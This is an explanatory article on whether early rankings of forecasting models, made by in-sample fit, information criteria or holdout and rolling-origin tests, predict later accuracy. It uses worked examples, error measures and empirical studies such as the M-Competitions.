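# Do early rankings of forecasting models predict later accuracy?

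## Training windows, forecast errors and ways to compare two rankings

Forecasting model selection means choosing one of several candidate models to predict a quantity, such as a shop's future sales or the future load on an electricity grid. Forecasters rank the candidates by the size of their errors on past data and use the top-ranked model. This works only to the extent that the early ranking holds in a later period.

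Forecasting starts from a time series, a sequence of observations in time order, written $y_1, y_2, y_3$ and so on. Every forecast has a forecast origin, the last point in time whose data the forecast may use, and a horizon, the number of periods between that origin and the point being forecast. A forecast of March sales from data up to the end of January has a horizon of two months. The origin is easy to get wrong in practice. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe a one-day-ahead model that needs summary figures for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is in effect a same-day model.

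Suppose a shop has monthly sales from January 2015 to December 2024. It might estimate each model's parameters on the eight years through 2022, which form the training window. It then forecasts 2023 with every model and ranks the models by their errors. The year 2023 is the validation window, and its data are not used in the estimation. After the shop has chosen a model, it uses 2024, the test period, only to check how the choice turned out. For a business in live operation, the test period is the future. A researcher has to imitate it by setting aside the end of a historical series and not using it until the choice is final.

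Some forecasters base an early ranking on in-sample fit instead of a validation window. In-sample fit is a model's error on the data used to estimate it. Others use rolling origin, which averages the errors of forecasts made from many successive points in time.

### The usual candidates

The simplest candidate is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value at every horizon, so $\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$, where the hat marks a forecast and $h$ is the horizon. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise with a mean of zero, no method can beat this forecast in theory. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any apparent win over it on such a series is luck. For data with a yearly pattern, the equivalent is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month of the previous year.

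Exponential smoothing replaces the last value with a weighted average of all past values, in which the weights shrink by a constant factor with age. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, write its basic form as

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha) f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the forecast for period $t$ and $\alpha$ usually lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the latest observation has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, then an eighth. With $\alpha = 1$ the formula collapses into the naive forecast. Extended versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, and the family often goes by the initials ETS, for error, trend and seasonality.

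ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict a series from a fixed number of its past values and past forecast errors, often after differencing, which replaces the values with their period-to-period changes. The Theta method combines the last observation with a trend function, such as a straight line. Basic exponential smoothing is mathematically equivalent to one ARIMA model, and the Theta method can reproduce exponential smoothing with a constant drift. Two models ranked next to each other may therefore be closely related and produce nearly identical forecasts.

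Machine-learning regression treats forecasting as an ordinary prediction problem. The forecaster cuts the series into rows, each with $p$ consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target, and trains a general-purpose algorithm, such as a random forest or a neural network, on those rows. A "model" here is often one setting of an algorithm's parameters, so a forecaster can produce a long list of candidates with little effort. Pretrained models, the newest family, are large neural networks already trained on many other series. They can forecast a new series without further estimation.

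### From errors to a ranking

A forecast error is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. To rank models, a forecaster has to boil down each model's errors to a single number. Three common choices, for $n$ forecasts, are the mean absolute error, the root mean squared error and the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_t^2}, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right|.$$

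MAE and RMSE are in the units of the series, which is harmless when all the models forecast the same series. It becomes a nuisance across several. An MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units a month and poor for one that sells 30, and a plain average over both products would reflect little except the big seller. MAPE removes the units but breaks down when an actual value is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a scaled error for this reason, the mean absolute scaled error:

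$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-1}|}.$$

The denominator of MASE is the average error that the naive one-step forecast would make over a training window of $T$ observations. On a single series every model has the same denominator, so MASE and MAE always rank the models the same way. The scaling matters when a forecaster wants one model for many series (aggregate selection), because the errors then have to be averaged across series. A forecaster who picks a model for each series separately (individual selection) does not need the scaling.

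The models are then ranked by error, with the smallest error at rank 1. The order can depend on the error measure, though. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is always 11. The other alternates with demand but is always 0.5 too low. The example then changes a single month's demand from 10 to 20 and leaves both forecasts as they were. The table adds MAPE and MASE. It assumes that demand alternated in the same way in the training window, so the naive forecast missed by 2 each month.

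| | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat forecast, original demand | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.2% | 0.50 |
| Zigzag forecast, original demand | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.6% | 0.25 |
| Flat forecast, one month at 20 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 12.7% | 0.90 |
| Zigzag forecast, one month at 20 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 9.3% | 0.75 |

With the original demand, the zigzag forecast ranks first on every measure. After the change, it still ranks first on MAE, MAPE and MASE, but the flat forecast beats it on RMSE. RMSE squares the errors, so the one large miss counts for more than the other nine months together, and the zigzag forecast missed that month by 10.5, compared with 9 for the flat forecast.

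The measures also disagree because each has a different ideal forecast, even for someone who knows the exact probabilities of every outcome. Petropoulos and colleagues note that the mean of the possible outcomes gives the lowest expected squared error, and the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. For a product that sells nothing in more than half of all weeks, the median is zero, so a model that always predicts zero can have the lowest MAE while being useless for ordering stock. MAPE favours low forecasts. The textbook chapter shows this with rolls of a fair die, whose average is 3.5. A constant forecast of 3.5 has an expected MAPE of 71%, compared with 61% for a forecast of 3 and 52% for a forecast of 2.

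An early ranking by MAPE and a later ranking by RMSE may differ even if neither the series nor the models have changed. A fair comparison of two periods uses the same measure in both.

### What an early loss can reveal about a later one

A model's loss is its error on whichever measure the forecaster has chosen. Let there be $m$ candidate models, and let $L_i^{\text{early}}$ be the loss of model $i$ on the data used to rank the models and $L_i^{\text{late}}$ its loss in the test period. The forecaster selects the model $s$ with the smallest early loss. The ideal choice would be the model $b$ with the smallest late loss. The question is what the forecaster can infer about the late losses from all the early ones.

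A manager who wants to know how far off next year's forecasts will be needs to estimate the level of the losses, but selecting a model requires only their order. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) illustrates the difference with four imaginary models and two ways of estimating their errors. One method's estimates are closer to the true errors on average but put the models in the wrong order, while the other's are further off but order them perfectly. Similarly, if the test period is harder to forecast and each model's loss rises by 5, the early losses are too low but still give the correct order. The order of two models depends on the loss differential, which is the difference between their losses at the same point in time. A shock that adds the same amount to both losses doesn't change it.

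Three measures of agreement recur in this field. Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, compares the two orderings in full. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s early rank and its late rank, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation coefficient equals 1 when two orderings are identical and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is 0 on average for unrelated orderings.

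The hit rate is the share of cases, usually series, in which the selected model $s$ is the best model $b$. Cerqueira and colleagues call it "accuracy". It ignores the ranking below first place. Picking at random from $m$ candidates would give an expected hit rate of $1/m$, so the same hit rate is a stronger result when there are more candidates.

Regret puts a price on a wrong choice. It is the selected model's test error in excess of the best candidate's, as a percentage of the latter:

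$$\text{regret} = 100 \times \frac{L_s^{\text{late}} - L_b^{\text{late}}}{L_b^{\text{late}}}.$$

A hit has a regret of zero. An average regret over many series can include those zeros or cover only the misses, and the two averages can differ widely. With a hit rate of 50%, the average over the misses is double the average over all series.

### Five models in two periods

Take five models, A to E, with the following errors.

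| Model | Early error | Early rank | Later error | Later rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 12 | 3 | -2 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 13 | 4 | -1 | 1 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 14 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so the rank correlation is $1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. The forecaster selects A, but B is the best model in the later period, so the case counts as a miss. The regret is $(12-10)/10$, or 20%.

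With only five models, a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence that the early ranking predicts later accuracy, even though 7 of the 10 pairs of models keep their order. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and 27 of those correlate with the early ranking at 0.5 or higher, so chance alone would produce such a result 22.5% of the time.

Other later errors, with the early errors left as they were, show how far the three measures can drift apart.

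| Later errors of A, B, C, D, E | Rank correlation | Top choice right? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 13, 11, 15 | 0.5 | No | 20% |
| 10.1, 10, 13, 14, 15 | 0.9 | No | 1% |
| 20, 10, 21, 22, 23 | 0.9 | No | 100% |
| 10, 15, 14, 13, 12 | 0.0 | Yes | 0% |

In the second and third rows, only A and B swap places, so in both the rank correlation is 0.9 and the top choice is wrong. The mistake hardly matters in one row but doubles the error in the other. Ranks don't show how far apart the models are, which is also why Hyndman and Koehler left rankings out of their own comparison of methods. In the last row, by contrast, the early ranking doesn't help predict the order of B to E, but the forecaster who picked A made the best possible choice.

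Rank correlation also depends on which models are in the list. If two very poor models join the original five and finish sixth and seventh in both periods, the rank correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.82, although the forecaster still picks A and still has a regret of 20%. A high rank correlation can therefore mean only that the early data separated the bad models from the decent ones, which is worth knowing but gives little help in choosing among the decent ones. Regret has a different weakness: it depends on how the loss is expressed. If the errors in the example are RMSEs and the forecaster switches to mean squared errors, the later losses of A and B become 144 and 100, and the regret from the same choice rises to 44% even though the ranks stay the same.

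A regret figure also needs a baseline. If the forecaster in the original example had picked one of the five models at random, the expected regret would have been 22%, the average of 20, 0, 30, 10 and 50. Following the early ranking gave a regret of 20%, two percentage points lower.

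## Ranking models by their fit to the training data

In-sample fit is the easiest basis for an early ranking, because the software computes the errors while it estimates each model and the forecaster doesn't have to hold back any data. According to Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, a survey of empirical studies, this practice assumes that the model with the best fit will also forecast best, and that the best model for one period ahead will also be the best for longer horizons. He found that neither assumption holds for many business and economic series. The first can fail even if the series' behaviour never changes, because estimation fits a model to the noise in the training data as well as to the pattern.

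### How extra parameters lower the training error

In linear regression the size of this effect follows from a short derivation. Let $y$ be the $n$ observations in the training window and $X$ a table of inputs with one column for each of $k$ coefficients. Suppose that

$$y = X\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ holds the true coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squared training errors. Its fitted values are $\hat{y} = Hy$, with $H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$. Multiplying by $H$ keeps whatever a combination of the $k$ inputs can reproduce and removes the rest. The true signal $X\beta$ passes through unchanged, so the training errors are what remains of the noise:

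$$y - \hat{y} = (I - H)\varepsilon.$$

The noise in $n$ observations has $n$ independent components, each with an average squared size of $\sigma^2$. The fit absorbs $k$ of them (in matrix terms, the trace of $H$ is $k$). The expected sum of squared training errors is therefore $\sigma^2(n-k)$, and the expected mean squared error is

$$E[\text{training error}] = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

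Now let the same inputs produce new outcomes with fresh noise, $y^* = X\beta + \varepsilon^*$. The model's errors are $\varepsilon^* - H\varepsilon$. The fresh noise contributes $\sigma^2$ per observation. The old noise is still in the estimated coefficients and contributes another $\sigma^2 k/n$. The two are independent, so they add up:

$$E[\text{error on new outcomes}] = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

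Suppose two models, both of which contain the true model, are fitted to 40 observations with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The small model has 2 coefficients. The large model adds six irrelevant variables, so it has 8 coefficients.

| | Expected training error | Expected error on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 coefficients | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 8 coefficients | 0.80 | 1.20 |

The large model's error is 16% lower than the small model's on the training data but 14% higher on the new outcomes. The large model never fits the training data worse, because it can match the small model by setting six coefficients to zero. If the noise is normally distributed, it has the smaller error on the new outcomes in only about 13% of samples. Makridakis gives the extreme case, a polynomial of degree $n-1$ drawn through $n$ data points. With $k = n$, the formulas give a training error of zero and an error of $2\sigma^2$ on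 new outcomes.

A small model can also predict worse than a large one. Suppose the small model leaves out a real effect, which adds $B$ to its mean squared error in both periods. Its expected error on new outcomes is then $1.05 + B$, so the large model predicts better only if $B$ exceeds 0.15. With $B = 0.10$, the small model still has a lower expected error than the correct large model, 1.15 against 1.20.

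Forecasters rarely see the same inputs twice, and in models such as ARIMA the inputs are past values of the series. The two formulas are therefore approximations, and they work best when the training window is long and the process is stable.

### Penalties for the number of parameters

Information criteria keep the ranking in-sample but charge each model for its parameters. They start from the likelihood $L$, the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that the estimated model assigns to the training data. The three most common are Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a version of it for short training windows (AICc) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

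$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2k, \qquad \text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\ln L + k\ln n.$$

The model with the lowest value ranks first. $k$ is the number of estimated parameters, including the noise variance. If the errors are normal, $-2\ln L$ equals $n$ times the logarithm of the mean squared training error, plus a constant that is the same for every model.

AIC corrects for the average amount of overfitting. On the scale of $2\ln L$, an estimated model fits the training data better than the true parameters would, by $k$ on average, and fits new data worse by $k$. The penalty of $2k$ offsets the total difference. This penalty is accurate only for large $n$, so AICc adds a correction that matters when $k$ is a sizeable fraction of $n$ and shrinks as the data grow. BIC instead approximates the probability of each candidate given the data, assuming all candidates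 were equally probable beforehand. Its penalty per parameter is higher than AIC's when there are at least eight observations.

The next table applies the criteria to the two regressions above, using their expected training errors of 0.95 and 0.80. The last column gives the share of samples in which the large model would rank first, even though its six extra variables are irrelevant.

| | 2 coefficients | 8 coefficients | Large model ranks first |
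|---|---|---|---|
| Fit alone | -2.1 | -8.9 | 100% |
| AIC | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.8% |
| AICc | 4.6 | 15.1 | 2.3% |
| BIC | 9.0 | 24.3 | 0.5% |

BIC looks best here only because the extra variables are useless. If they matter, a heavy penalty becomes a disadvantage. The large model forecasts better once $B$ exceeds 0.15. With training errors at their expected values, AIC selects the large model once $B$ reaches about 0.13, AICc at 0.28 and BIC only at 0.44. When $B$ is between 0.15 and 0.44, BIC therefore leaves out variables that would improve the forecasts.

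All three criteria assume that future data will come from the same process as the training data. AIC also assumes that the model is correctly specified. Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, notes that Takeuchi worked out the proper penalty for misspecified models in 1976.

The likelihoods must also be comparable. A model of sales and a model of the logarithm of sales describe different data, so their likelihoods are on different scales. Differencing the series for an ARIMA model also changes the data and removes an observation. The value of $k$ can be disputed too. Exponential smoothing needs starting values for its level, trend and seasonal pattern, and Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, examined arguments for and against counting them as parameters. A monthly seasonal model has about a dozen such values, so counting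 them can raise its AIC by more than 20 points.

The criteria often select different models. *Combining and Pooling Forecasts Based on Selection Criteria* (Barrow, Kourentzes and Petropoulos) applied AIC and BIC to series from the M3-Competition, a public collection of 3,003 series for testing forecasting methods. The table gives the share of series for which the two criteria disagreed.

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
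|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 13.5% | 27.3% | 42.9% |
| ARIMA | 20.9% | 49.5% | 61.3% |

Monthly data allow seasonal models, which have many more parameters, so the difference between the AIC and BIC penalties can more often change which model ranks first. This made little difference to accuracy on the monthly series, where the mean percentage error was 14.38% after selection by AIC and 14.29% after selection by BIC, probably because the criteria often choose different but closely related models with similar forecasts. On the yearly series, where the two criteria chose different models least often, the gap was one percentage point, with errors of 18.86% for AIC and 17.86% for BIC.

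### The measured link between fit and later accuracy

*Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) collects studies that compared fit with later accuracy long before researchers had thousands of series to work with. In 1956, Ferber estimated seven models of total US savings on data from 1923 to 1940 and used them to forecast 1947 to 1949. The models' R², the share of the variation in the training data that a model reproduces, was only weakly related to their later accuracy. In 1975, Mayer reviewed 99 comparisons from economics journals and concluded that fit was a poor guide to later accuracy. Sexton compared six models of house values in 77 Minnesota counties, estimated on data from 1974 to 1980, and also found little relationship. Elliott and Baier's models of changes in interest rates had an R² as high as 0.996 but were less accurate than the naive forecast one month ahead.

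These studies don't isolate the effect of overfitting. A world war separates Ferber's training and test periods, so the economy may have changed enough to alter the ranking. R² is also a poor measure for series that move slowly, because the naive forecast fits them closely too.

The best-known figures come from Makridakis's survey, which reports a correlation between fit and later accuracy of around 0.2 for the first three horizons, falling towards 0.1 by the fifth and to zero by the twelfth. At 0.2, fit accounts for only 4% of the variation in later accuracy. Makridakis took these figures from two earlier works. *The art and science of forecasting* (Makridakis, 1986) assessed the state of the whole field rather than reporting a single experiment. *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) compared the distributions of fitting errors and later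 forecast errors, and found large discrepancies.

In the survey, Makridakis did not say whether the correlations run across models or across series. A correlation across the models for one series bears directly on model selection, whereas one across series mostly reflects whether the series that were easy to fit were also easy to forecast.

The survey also reports how far training errors understate later ones. Forecasters often use training errors to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should miss only 5% of outcomes. In a 1987 study, these intervals missed 17% of outcomes one period ahead and 26% six periods ahead. This is strong evidence that in-sample fit understates later errors, but weaker evidence that it ranks the models wrongly.

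Pant and Starbuck (1990), in *Innocents in the Forest*, tested the order itself. They used the original M-Competition of 1982, in which Makridakis and colleagues had compared 21 extrapolation methods on 1,001 series. Pant and Starbuck ranked the methods by fit and again by the accuracy of their forecasts. They repeated the exercise with the 13 methods that adjusted for seasonality, which Armstrong considers the more reasonable test. Armstrong reports these rank correlations:

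| | One period ahead | Six periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 13 seasonal methods, MAPE | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 21 methods, RMSE | -0.11 | -0.08 |
| 13 seasonal methods, RMSE | -0.15 | -0.20 |
| 13 seasonal methods, RMSE on standardised data | 0.16 | -0.18 |

By MAPE, the fit ranking predicted accuracy somewhat for the next period and much less for the sixth. Even the correlation of 0.49 is modest evidence, since two unrelated orderings of 13 methods would agree at least that well just under 5% of the time. With so few methods, the negative correlations are too small to suggest that a good fit makes forecasts worse. RMSE is also a bad measure to average over 1,001 series in different units. Armstrong cites a case from the same competition in which large errors on five series determined which method appeared best by RMSE. Pant and Starbuck similarly concluded that better-fitting models would predict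 better if researchers replaced squared errors with more reliable measures.

Pant and Starbuck's result is about ranking methods over a whole collection of series, as in aggregate selection. Individual selection by fit, which Fildes and Petropoulos later tested, uses only the errors on one series at a time. Armstrong concludes from the evidence as a whole that fit is a weak measure of forecasting ability, though a model that can't explain any of the past is unlikely to be useful.

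### How luck in training becomes error later

The regression formulas describe averages over many samples. Hansen (the 2010 paper cited above for Takeuchi's penalty) derived how fit to the training data relates to later accuracy within a single sample, and found a much tighter link.

Hansen's simplest example is estimating a mean. Suppose a shop's daily sales vary around a true mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the average over 25 training days is 103. Forecasting 103 instead of 100 lowers the sum of squared training errors by $25 \times 3^2 = 225$, but raises the expected sum over the next 25 days by the same amount. If the training average were 101, both changes would be 25. So the further the training average is from the true mean, the more forecasting with it reduces the training error and increases the expected later error.

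For a correctly specified model with $k$ parameters, let $\eta$ be the amount by which $2\ln L$ on the training data exceeds its value at the true parameters. Let $\tilde{\eta}$ be the same difference on an equally long stretch of later data. In large samples,

$$\eta = Z_1^\top Z_1, \qquad \tilde{\eta} = -Z_1^\top Z_1 + 2 Z_1^\top Z_2,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent lists of $k$ standard normal numbers, one for the noise in each period. The term $Z_1^\top Z_1$ enters both expressions with opposite signs. On average $\eta$ is $k$ and $\tilde{\eta}$ is $-k$, which is where AIC gets its penalty of $2k$. For any particular sample, the expected value of $\tilde{\eta}$ is $-\eta$. The correlation between them is about -0.58, whatever the number of parameters.

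The same algebra applies to the six irrelevant variables in the regression example. If they raise the fit by 6 points on this scale, the average gain, the large model has an 11% chance of beating the small one on new outcomes. If they raise it by 12 points, the chance falls to 4%. A larger gain in training lowers the chance here because all of the gain is noise.

Hansen splits a model's observed fit into three parts: its genuine quality, ordinary noise that would be there even with the true parameters, and "deceptive noise", which is the overfit $\eta$. Genuine quality carries over to later data, so fit can still predict later accuracy when the candidates differ widely in quality. When they are about equally good, deceptive noise has more influence on which one ranks first. A field of similar models would therefore tend to produce near-zero correlations between fit and later accuracy, like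 those in Makridakis's survey, although a changing series could also produce them. Hansen shows that selection alone can cause a large gap between training and later errors while every parameter stays constant, so such a gap doesn't prove that conditions have changed.

Information criteria remove only part of the problem. Their penalties depend on the number of parameters, $k$, so they subtract the average overfit for a model of that size, not the model's actual overfit. AIC and BIC therefore rank models with the same number of parameters exactly as likelihood does. Hansen considers standard criteria poorly suited to choosing among many models of similar quality, since a longer list of candidates makes a lucky winner more likely.

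### The case for in-sample evidence

Ranking models on later data avoids rewarding overfitting, but it requires holding back observations that could have been used to fit the models. Economists have debated this drawback mostly for tests of predictability, such as whether the ratio of dividends to share prices helps predict stock returns. Many researchers used to dismiss a predictor that was significant in-sample if it failed out-of-sample. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, objected that the out-of-sample test may have failed to detect a predictor that works.

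They first argue that in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable at avoiding false positives if both use correct critical values. An irrelevant variable always improves the fit, but the critical values of a standard $t$-test or $F$-test already allow for that. Out-of-sample tests also don't protect against a search through many predictors, because a researcher who has seen the out-of-sample result can still try another variable.

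The choice then depends on power, the probability of detecting a relationship that exists. Inoue and Kilian simulated a persistent predictor of varying strength and first estimated the model on 30% to 70% of the data. In every setting, the in-sample tests had more power than the out-of-sample tests. When they allowed for a search over two candidate predictors and adjusted the critical values, the one-sided $t$-test still had more power than the out-of-sample tests. The $F$-test had more power than out-of-sample tests with a single split, but sometimes less than those that re-estimated the model at each new forecast origin.

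Inoue and Kilian distinguished this question from the choice of a forecasting model, for which a misspecified model may be preferable. By the regression formulas, if leaving out a real predictor adds 0.02 to the mean squared error of the forecasts, and estimating its coefficient from 40 observations adds $1/40$, or 0.025, the forecaster should leave it out. With 100 observations, estimation adds only 0.01, so the forecaster should include it. Forecasts may therefore be better without a variable even when a powerful test correctly shows that it matters.

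Losing the withheld data also makes model selection inefficient, whether researchers use a single split or an expanding training window. Diebold (2017), in *On inefficiency of pseudo out of sample*, credits Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, with a rigorous explanation of this inefficiency.

*Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting* (Billah, King and colleagues, 2005; journal version 2006) provides the most direct evidence for ordinary forecasting models. The paper tests ways of choosing among simple exponential smoothing, a version with a trend, and a version with a trend and seasonality. It compares information criteria with ranking the methods on a withheld part of the sample and with always using the most general version. AIC was the best basis for automatic selection on simulated data and on M3 series. Snyder and Ord describe its advantage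 over ranking on withheld data as slight.

Barrow and colleagues' results on the M3 series are more mixed. Selection by AIC gave a lower mean percentage error than selection on validation data for monthly series, 14.38% against 14.79%, and a marginally lower one for quarterly series, 9.89% against 9.95%. For yearly series, selection on validation data gave the lower error, 17.85% against 18.86%, and BIC did as well as validation. The yearly series have at most 41 observations, and the pattern is consistent with plain AIC tending to admit too many parameters when series are that short.

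### Which in-sample ranking to trust, and when

The critics are right about raw fit when the candidates differ in flexibility and the training window is short, but their objection matters less with more data. If the two regressions had 4,000 observations instead of 40, their expected training errors would be 0.9995 and 0.998, and their expected errors on new outcomes would be 1.0005 and 1.002. Any real difference in quality above 0.0015 would outweigh the overfitting.

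Ranking models by raw fit can also work when all the candidates are fairly simple. *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* (2023) compared selection rules for 15 exponential smoothing models on more than 90,000 series. It found that simple in-sample errors could select models effectively, especially when they focused on the most recent observations. Focusing on recent errors gives more weight to patterns still present when the forecast begins.

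The case for ranking models by their fit to the training data is strongest when data are scarce and the candidates belong to one family, as in Billah and colleagues' comparison. With so little data, an information criterion still uses every observation, whereas a validation window of six or eight points gives a very noisy ranking. The case is weaker at long horizons, because the usual likelihood reflects errors one period ahead. It also depends on a stable process, although ranking models on withheld data assumes some stability too.

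An information criterion is little help in comparing an ARIMA model, a random forest and a planner's own judgement. Their likelihoods, if they have any, aren't comparable, and a planner's judgement has no countable parameters. All three can be compared by their forecast errors on later data. In *Sliding simulation* (1990), Makridakis chose a method separately for each horizon by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. On 111 of the M-Competition series, this approach beat the competition's best single method by a large margin.

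## Ranking models by holdout, rolling-origin and cross-validation tests

A forecaster who ranks models on withheld data must decide which observations to withhold, how many origins to forecast from and whether to re-estimate the models at each one. These choices can change which model ranks first.

To compare the procedures on one short series, suppose a shop has 60 months of sales when it chooses a model. The test period then begins with month 61.

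### Tests that keep the order of time

The simplest procedure is a single holdout:

1. Estimate every candidate on months 1 to 48.
2. Forecast months 49 to 60 with each candidate, all from origin 48.
3. Average each candidate's 12 errors and rank the candidates.
4. Re-estimate the winner on all 60 months and use it from month 61.

Step 4 also applies to every other procedure. The model put into use therefore always differs slightly from the one that ranked first, because it is fitted to more data.

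With a rolling origin, the shop estimates the candidates on months 1 to 48 but forecasts only month 49. It then adds month 49 to the training window, re-estimates the candidates, forecasts month 50, and repeats this until it has forecast month 60. This gives 12 errors at a horizon of one month, whereas the single holdout gives one error at each of 12 horizons.

The shop could instead forecast all the way to month 60 from every origin. It would then have 12 errors at one month ahead, 11 at two months and so on down to one at 12 months, for a total of 78. Because these errors all concern the same 12 months, they provide far less information than 78 independent errors would. An unusual month 55, for example, would affect seven of them. If the shop forecasts only up to three months ahead, it can stop at origin 57 and have ten errors at each horizon, or continue to origin 59 and have 12, 11 and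 10. A software guide hosted by the R Project describes both options and recommends the second for short series, where every observation matters.

The training window in this example expands from 48 months at the first origin to 59 at the last. A sliding window would stay at 48 months, moving from months 1–48 to months 12–59. Sliding windows suit series whose old data have become misleading, but they discard useful observations when the series is stable.

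Updating a model at a new origin means adding the latest data but keeping the old parameters, while re-estimating it means fitting the parameters again too. Suppose the shop uses exponential smoothing and, at origin 48, has an estimated smoothing weight of 0.3 and a current level of 200. Sales in month 49 are 220. To update the model, the shop keeps the weight and moves the level to $0.3 \times 220 + 0.7 \times 200 = 206$, which is the forecast for month 50. To re-estimate it, the shop also estimates a new weight from all 49 months. For a regression on past sales, updating means using the newest values with the old coefficients. A holdout test with one origin involves neither updating nor re-estimating.

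Re-estimating 100 models at each of 12 origins takes 1,200 estimations. A common compromise is to re-estimate once per block of observations and only update the models in between. With five blocks of 12 months, the shop estimates each model on the first block and tests it on the second, then estimates it on the first two and tests it on the third, and so on. Four estimations per model yield 48 errors, but a quarter of those errors come from models estimated on only a year of data. Machine-learning researchers call such test-then-train schemes "prequential".

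Another option is to repeat the holdout at random origins. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020) drew ten origins per series. At each origin, they trained on the preceding 60% of the series' length and validated on the following 10%. For the shop, that means training on 36 months and validating on the next 6, with origins anywhere from month 36 to month 54. The ten validation windows yield 60 errors, but they overlap and cover the months unevenly. Only one of the 19 possible origins reaches month 60, so with ten independent draws there is a 58% chance that the ranking leaves out the most recent month.

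### Tests that train on both sides

Cross-validation gives up the order of time in exchange for more errors. It needs the data in rows, as in machine-learning regression. With five past values as inputs, the shop's 60 months become 55 rows, whose targets are months 6 to 60. Ordinary cross-validation with five folds works as follows:

1. Shuffle the rows and divide them into five folds of 11.
2. Set one fold aside, estimate the model on the other 44 rows and predict the 11 missing targets.
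3. Repeat this until every fold has had its turn, then average the 55 errors.

Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffling, so the folds are months 6 to 16, 17 to 27 and so on up to 50 to 60. The hv-blocked version also drops some training rows on each side of the validation block. If the shop drops five rows on each side, no observation appears in both a training row and a validation row. The training set then shrinks to 34 rows for a middle fold and 39 for the first or last.

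Dropping neighbours after shuffling removes many more training rows, because the validation rows are scattered across the whole series. Cerqueira and colleagues tested this variant as "modified" cross-validation and warned that it can leave too little training data. In the shop's case, only four or five of the 44 training rows would remain on average.

| Procedure | Estimations per model | Errors | Months covered |
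|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | 1 | 12 | 49–60, once each |
| Rolling origin, one month ahead, expanding or sliding | 12 | 12 | 49–60, once each |
| Rolling origin, up to 12 months ahead | 12 | 78 | 49–60, up to 12 times each |
| Rolling origin in five blocks | 4 | 48 | 13–60, once each |
| Repeated holdout, ten random origins | 10 | 60 | within 37–60, unevenly |
| Ordinary, blocked or hv-blocked cross-validation | 5 | 55 | 6–60, once each |

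### The trouble with a single origin

*Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) reviewed how researchers ran such tests and found that they had paid much more attention to choosing series and error measures than to choosing forecast origins. For a single series, Tashman recommended using rolling origins, re-estimating the coefficients and testing on more than one period.

Testing from a single origin can rank a poor model first. Suppose the shop's sales are 100 in every month except month 48, when a promotion raises them to 130. The two candidates are the naive forecast and a poor model that always predicts 110. From origin 48, the naive forecast predicts 130 for the whole next year, so its mean absolute error is 30. The poor model's is 10, so it ranks first. With a rolling origin and forecasts one month ahead, the naive forecast is off by 30 only in month 49. Its mean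 absolute error over the year falls to 2.5, and it ranks first.

Rolling the origin through one year only partly solves the problem, because all the errors still come from that year. If the economy was in recession that year, the ranking shows which model forecasts well in recessions. That is why it helps to test models in several periods, which might fall in different phases of the business cycle.

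In 1990, Makridakis proposed sliding simulation, which uses out-of-sample errors from rolling tests to choose both the forecasting method for each horizon and that method's settings. A shop might therefore use one smoothing weight to forecast next month and another to forecast six months ahead. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) credits this work with the first use of expanding-window validation in time series forecasting.

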